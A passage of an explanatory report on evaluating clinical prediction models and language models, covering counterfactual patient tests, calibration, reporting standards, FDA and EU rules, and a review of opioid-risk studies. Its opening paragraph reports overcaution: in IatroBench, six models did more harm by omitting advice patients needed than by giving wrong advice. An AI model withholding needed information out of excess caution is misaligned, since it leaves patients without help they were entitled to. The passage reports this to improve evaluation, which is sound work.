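Rewarding caution too much produces a different failure, in which models leave out what the patient needed to know. *IatroBench* (2026) measured the harm from such omissions and from wrong advice in six models, and all six did more harm by omission. GPT-5.2 had the lowest harm score for wrong advice, 0.09, but scored 1.13 for omissions. Claude Opus had the lowest omission score, 0.79, though a Claude Opus model also did the grading. An evaluation that rewards declining should therefore also count cases in which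 the model could have helped safely but did not.

### Changing only the patient

Subgroup comparisons are hard to interpret for risk models because the groups contain different patients. With a language model, researchers can change only one detail of a case, such as "a 58-year-old man" to "a 58-year-old woman", and compare the advice. Any systematic difference must come from the model, because prevalence and severity are identical.

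Three precautions are needed:

- Clinicians must first decide where the advice should stay the same. Abdominal pain in a young woman rightly prompts a pregnancy test.
- The researchers need a baseline, because models vary from one run to the next. If the advice changes in 12 of 100 cases when the patient's race changes, but in 9 of 100 when the researchers simply repeat the question, race explains little of the difference.
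- They should record the direction of each change. Ten patients sent to hospital unnecessarily and ten wrongly kept at home would cancel out in an average.

Changing the language of a question is harder than changing the patient's sex or race, because the right advice can depend on the country. In Bean's experiment, a model advised a British participant to call Australia's emergency number. The grader also needs checking in each language. If it is stricter in Japanese than in English, a model will seem to give Japanese speakers worse advice even when the advice is equally good.

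This method cannot show how a model responds to the different ways people write. A patient with little schooling or limited English may describe the same chest pain quite differently from other patients, and only tests with real users, like Bean's, can show how that affects the model's answers.

### When the model gives a probability

Some language models produce a risk estimate, either because someone asks for a percentage or because developers read off the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes". The methods from the earlier sections apply to these estimates: the AUC, calibration, net benefit at a chosen threshold, subgroup checks and local validation.

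*Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (Shafiq, Dang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a medical language model to estimate the probability of 1,443 outcomes in emergency patients, such as death or admission to intensive care. Its average AUC was 0.91, higher than that of the earlier systems, but it also used records from the four days before arrival, which they did not. With the same inputs as the earlier systems, it scored 0.890, compared with 0.894 for the best of them.

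At a different hospital, the language model's AUC fell to 0.78. Gradient boosting, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, reached 0.82 after training on data from that hospital's patients. The language model exceeded that only after the researchers trained it further on local data, which raised its AUC to 0.86.

A regression equation returns the same risk whenever the inputs are the same, but a language model asked for a percentage may give a different one if somebody rewords the question or lists the symptoms in another order. It therefore needs an extra test, in which researchers can give it each case in several wordings and count the patients whose risk crosses the decision threshold only because the wording changed.

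## What guidelines and regulators ask for, and what studies report

Statisticians publish recommendations on which checks a medical model should undergo, journals ask authors to follow reporting standards, and regulators set out what a manufacturer should show before selling a device. These expectations only partly overlap, and many published studies meet few of them.

### The recommended core set

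Van Calster and colleagues wrote their guidance for STRATOS, an international group that advises on statistical methods. For models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, they recommend that researchers always report:

1. the AUC
2. a smoothed calibration plot
3. a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
4. a plot of the predicted risks, drawn separately for patients with and without the condition

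The plot of predicted risks shows how many patients lie close to the decision threshold, where a small error could change the treatment. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, most women with benign tumours had very low predicted risks, while most women with cancer had moderate to high risks, spread over a wider range.

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* assesses 32 measures against two criteria. A measure had to be proper, and it had to describe either statistical performance alone or the value of decisions, with the harm of each error correctly weighted. In the published version, 17 measures met both criteria.

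| Kind of performance | Reviewed | Met both | Measures that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 3 | 1 | AUPRC, partial AUC |
| Calibration | 6 | 6 | None |
| Overall | 9 | 7 | Discrimination slope, mean absolute prediction error |
| Classification | 11 | 0 | All, including accuracy, F1 and the MCC |
| Clinical utility | 3 | 3 | None |

The expected calibration error met both criteria but is not in the core set. Van Calster and colleagues prefer the calibration plot because a model can overestimate low risks and underestimate high ones, and a single number does not show this.

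Their advice also depends on the stage of the work. In internal validation, the observed-to-expected ratio and the calibration slope may be enough, because the model is tested on the same population it was built on. Researchers comparing several models on one dataset can add a strictly proper overall measure such as the Brier score. Van Calster and colleagues reject the net reclassification improvement, which is often used to show that a new predictor improves a model, because it is improper.

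The core set omits results by subgroup and the uncertainty of an individual patient's risk. A study could therefore report all four items for a model that fails in younger patients. The researchers do suggest subgroup calibration plots as a further check, and they drew them for ADNEX by menopausal status. Vickers, who helped to invent decision curves, co-wrote the guidance, but the recommendation does not depend on his method alone, since expected cost also met both criteria.

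### Why image analysis needs other measures

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) gives researchers a procedure for choosing measures to test image analysis software. The software may classify a whole image, find lesions in it or outline a tumour pixel by pixel. Researchers first describe the task and then pick measures that suit it, rather than all using one core set.

True negatives are the main reason for the difference. Suppose a scan has a million pixels and a tumour covers 1,000 of them. Software marks 1,000 pixels as tumour, 800 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 99.96%, but software that marked nothing would reach 99.9%. F1, which image researchers call the Dice score, is 0.80 for the first and 0 for the second. F1 ignores true negatives, which is helpful when they are background pixels but a flaw when they are healthy people who should be left alone.

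The two sets of advice conflict when software classifies a whole image, for example by giving a mammogram a percentage risk of cancer, but not over lesion detection, which Van Calster and colleagues do not address. For whole images, *Metrics Reloaded* includes balanced accuracy and the MCC among its options, while Van Calster and colleagues advise against both. If a doctor will act on the risk, Van Calster and colleagues' core set is the better guide, because the decision is the same whether the risk came from an image or a blood test.

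### Standards for reporting and appraisal

Three recent standards apply to studies of medical AI. Each updates an older checklist or appraisal tool.

| Standard | Who uses it | What it covers on performance |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Authors of prediction model studies | The measures used, such as discrimination, calibration and clinical utility, and results with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups |
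| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Reviewers judging how far to trust such a study | Whether the researchers evaluated performance properly, including calibration |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Authors of diagnostic accuracy studies | Estimates such as sensitivity and specificity with their precision, and any analysis of how accuracy varies |

None of these standards governs approval. A paper can comply with TRIPOD+AI and still report very poor calibration, and a study with a low risk of bias can provide good evidence that a model is useless. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that the related standards for trials and early live evaluations also set no minimum score for a model.

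### What the US regulator asks for

The main American document is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a non-binding draft issued in January 2025. For the 2026 fiscal year, the FDA planned to finalise it only if resources allowed, according to MedTech Dive. In October 2026, with the guidance still a draft, the agency made it a top priority for the next 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

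| Topic | What the draft recommends |
|---|---|
| Subgroups | A plan that generally covers sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital and equipment, plus the user's skill where relevant |
| Test data | Data from hospitals other than those used in development; three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate |
| Success criteria | Set before the study and clinically justified |
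| Thresholds | An explanation of how the manufacturer chose them |
| Calibration | For prognostic devices, possibly a calibration analysis, a discrimination analysis or both, among other methods |
| Uncertainty | Information on the uncertainty of the device's outputs and of the reference diagnosis |

The FDA explains the subgroup plan by warning that "acceptable performance in certain subgroups may mask lower performance in other subgroups". The draft goes further than the core set on subgroups.

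The draft is weaker on calibration. A manufacturer could read its wording on prognostic devices as permission to submit only an AUC, though FDA reviewers can ask for more. The draft also uses "calibration" for the routine adjustment of equipment, so the word does not always refer to predicted risks.

To assess uncertainty, the FDA suggests studies of repeatability and reproducibility, which test whether a device gives consistent results when someone repeats the measurement. Such studies are useful for a scanner or an ultrasound tool. But a formula like QRISK3 always returns the same risk for the same inputs, even if that risk is wrong, so repeatability studies don't measure the uncertainty that bootstrap intervals do.

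Three sites are also too few to show how much performance varies between hospitals, and it varied widely for the COVID-19 model described earlier.

The FDA says that reader studies typically provide the main evidence of performance for software that helps doctors interpret images, but these studies cannot show whether patients benefit.

Under the FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe planned changes in advance and make them without a new submission once the FDA has authorised the plan. The plan might cover periodic recalibration, which would make drift easier to correct.

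Rules for generative AI are at an earlier stage. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper to seek views on how to assess the risks of devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Taylor reports that the agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI during the 2027 fiscal year.

### European rules

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI that informs clinical decisions as high-risk, according to Bellibatlu and colleagues. Manufacturers must therefore show that a product conforms to the law, and meet rules on transparency and human oversight. In the instructions for use, they must also state the system's accuracy and the metrics they used to measure it, but the Act does not set a minimum accuracy. For AI in medical devices, these duties start in August 2027 at the earliest.

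### What studies report

*Risk prediction models for prolonged postoperative opioid use* (Liao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of models that predict which patients will still be taking opioids more than 30 days after surgery, and checked each study against four benchmarks. A hospital could use such a model to decide whom to follow up.

| What the study had | Studies, of 35 |
|---|---|
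| An AUC | 35 |
| Some calibration result | 22 |
| A decision curve | 11 |
| A test on patients from another place or period | 9 |
| A low risk of bias | 6 |
| All four benchmarks (everything except the AUC) | 4 |

All 35 studies had an AUC because Liao and colleagues excluded any study without one. The count of 22 for calibration is generous because Brier scores and goodness-of-fit tests counted towards it, and these are weak evidence of good calibration. The benchmarks also record whether researchers ran a check, not whether the model did well on it.

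Four of the 35 studies met every benchmark, and all four tested the same algorithm on patients in Taiwan. Two of them included only 34 and 41 patients with prolonged opioid use, well below the usual minimum of 100.

Studies that reported calibration had a pooled AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.86 for studies that didn't. Checking calibration can't lower an AUC, so the gap, if it is real, must come from other differences between the studies. Liao and colleagues suggest weaker validation or selective reporting as explanations. Their table supports this, because the four highest AUCs, from 0.90 to 0.99, all came from studies that reported no calibration result and didn't test their models on outside patients.

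The evidence for the gap is weak, however. Liao and colleagues tested whether ten study characteristics were linked to the AUC. Calibration reporting had the lowest p-value, 0.025, but the link was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

One review of one clinical problem cannot show how common these omissions are across medicine, but Patel and colleagues found the same gap in studies of Epic's tools. They could not pool calibration results because most of the studies had none. White and colleagues found that published AUCs cluster just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which suggests that even this widely reported measure may be selected for publication.

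### Why practice lags

In a 2026 editorial, *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues blame a research culture that rewards publication more than reliable evidence. They complain that researchers report performance to two or three decimal places without a confidence interval and often use a 50% threshold that no clinician chose. They want leading journals to reject studies unless they include external validation on a large enough dataset, tests across subgroups and settings, and a report of calibration and uncertainty. The editorial is opinion and includes no count of how often these faults occur.

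Convenience probably matters too. An AUC needs only scores and outcomes, whereas a decision curve needs a range of thresholds that clinicians consider reasonable. Some tools produce points instead of a probability, and researchers have to convert the points into risks before checking calibration. This may explain a few of the omissions in the opioid review, where four of the 13 studies without calibration tested scoring systems. Most of the others could have drawn a calibration plot from the data they had. An author with a good AUC has little to gain from doing so, because the plot might show that the risks are wrong.

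Experts also disagree about which measures to use. Cabitza and colleagues recommend choosing models by "local" AUC values, or by average net benefit, within the range of thresholds that matters to clinicians. Van Calster and colleagues warn against the partial AUC, which is similar to the local AUC. Jurman, who had argued for the MCC with Chicco, co-wrote the editorial that lists it among the unstable measures because it changes with prevalence.

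The editorial also describes calibration as more robust and transportable than measures that depend on a threshold or on prevalence. The evidence on drift gives reason to doubt this, since EuroSCORE's calibration worsened over a decade while its AUC held steady.

### Fixed pass marks or case-by-case judgement

Bellibatlu and colleagues want fixed limits, arguing that a continuous score makes it hard to see whether a model has met the standard. Their framework, RISED, comes with default limits taken from earlier research. They also cite evidence that companies fixed biased products after auditors publicly named the companies.

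On records from 99,492 hospital stays of people with diabetes, a model passed a test of whether recoding the same information changes its output. It failed tests of subgroup performance and threshold choice, and an overall AUC would have revealed neither failure. AUCs differed by 0.26 between subgroups, and moving the decision threshold changed up to 49% of the decisions.

A good model can also fail either limit. In the 1,000-patient example, lowering the threshold from 10% to 2% changes the flag for 293 patients, or 29%, although nothing is wrong with the model. The share depends on how far the threshold moves and how many patients have risks between the two thresholds. A subgroup's AUC can be lower just because its members are more alike.

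Others prefer to judge each case. Van Calster and colleagues say that no AUC value alone makes a model useful, whether the disease is common or rare. In *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer doctors, Wang, Dou and colleagues (2026) expect performance to drop on new patients and advise looking for the cause before rejecting a model. They cite colorectal cancer models that ranked patients acceptably but needed recalibration for each country. A fixed limit on calibration error would have ruled out these models, though a simple adjustment could fix them. Wang and colleagues do set one firm rule, that a model with a high AUC but poor calibration and no net benefit is not ready for use.

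When standards are judged case by case, a developer can lower them after seeing the results. Eniolade avoided this by fixing the kidney models' pass marks in advance. The FDA's draft combines the two approaches. Each manufacturer sets its own success criteria, but must do so before the study and justify them clinically. A manufacturer could still choose easy criteria, so this works only if reviewers are willing to challenge them.

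Net benefit comes closest to a pass mark that suits every model, because each model has to beat the best alternative, including current practice, rather than an arbitrary score. Somebody still has to choose the threshold for each decision, however. A model that passes on average can also do worse than current practice in a subgroup, so evaluators need to repeat the comparison in every group large enough to measure.
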